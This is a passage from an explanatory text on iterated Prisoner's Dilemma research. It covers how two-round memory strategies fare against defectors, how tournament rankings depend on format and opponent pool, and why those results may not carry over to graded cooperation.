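Each of the three two-round strategies took over in all 50 of its trials when 10 players using it entered a population of 90 constant defectors. Li and colleagues conclude that the strategies have an unconditional advantage over defection. But in 20-round games without errors, tit-for-two-tats does better than constant defectors only if it makes up more than about 6% of the population. The 10% starting share was above this threshold, but a single newcomer would usually have failed.

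Li and colleagues' results also give little reason to think that remembering a second round increases cooperation. Populations with only one-round strategies and populations with only two-round strategies both cooperated in 80% of moves. In the mixed population, cooperation fell from 84% without errors to 55% when players misplayed 20% of their moves, and outcomes then varied widely between runs.

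### How the opponents decide the result

In a larger set of tournaments, success also depended on the opponents and the format. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) reports 45,600 tournaments among random selections from 195 strategies in the Axelrod library. Some had a fixed number of rounds, others ended at random, and half included errors. The strategy with the best typical rank was different in each of the four formats, and tit-for-tat wasn't among the top 15 in any of them.

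Earlier tournament winners often ranked lower when they faced a larger variety of opponents. The 16-state machine that Harper and colleagues had trained with noise adapted best, ranking between second and fourth in every format. Training under varied and imperfect conditions thus seems to produce strategies that work more widely.

In most formats, the winners cooperated about as often as the average player in their tournament. A high score can therefore mean only that a strategy suits its opponents. In a mostly uncooperative pool, for example, a strategy can win by defecting often. To find out whether a strategy sustains cooperation, researchers also have to test it against copies of itself, with errors, and in a population whose composition changes.

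The library is also an unusual sample of opponents. *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* took 164 strategies from it, of which 88 use the entire history of a match and only 29 use exactly one round. Results against these strategies may be of little use for predicting how a learner with a short memory would do among others like itself.

These tournaments allow only two actions, so their rankings can't be applied directly to graded cooperation. With linear payoffs, a reactive rule keeps the same long-run average score against another reactive rule when actions become graded, but many of the leading strategies count defections or look for exact sequences of moves. A graded pool would also need opponents with no two-action counterpart, such as one that always gives slightly less than it received, which would exploit rules that ignore small shortfalls.
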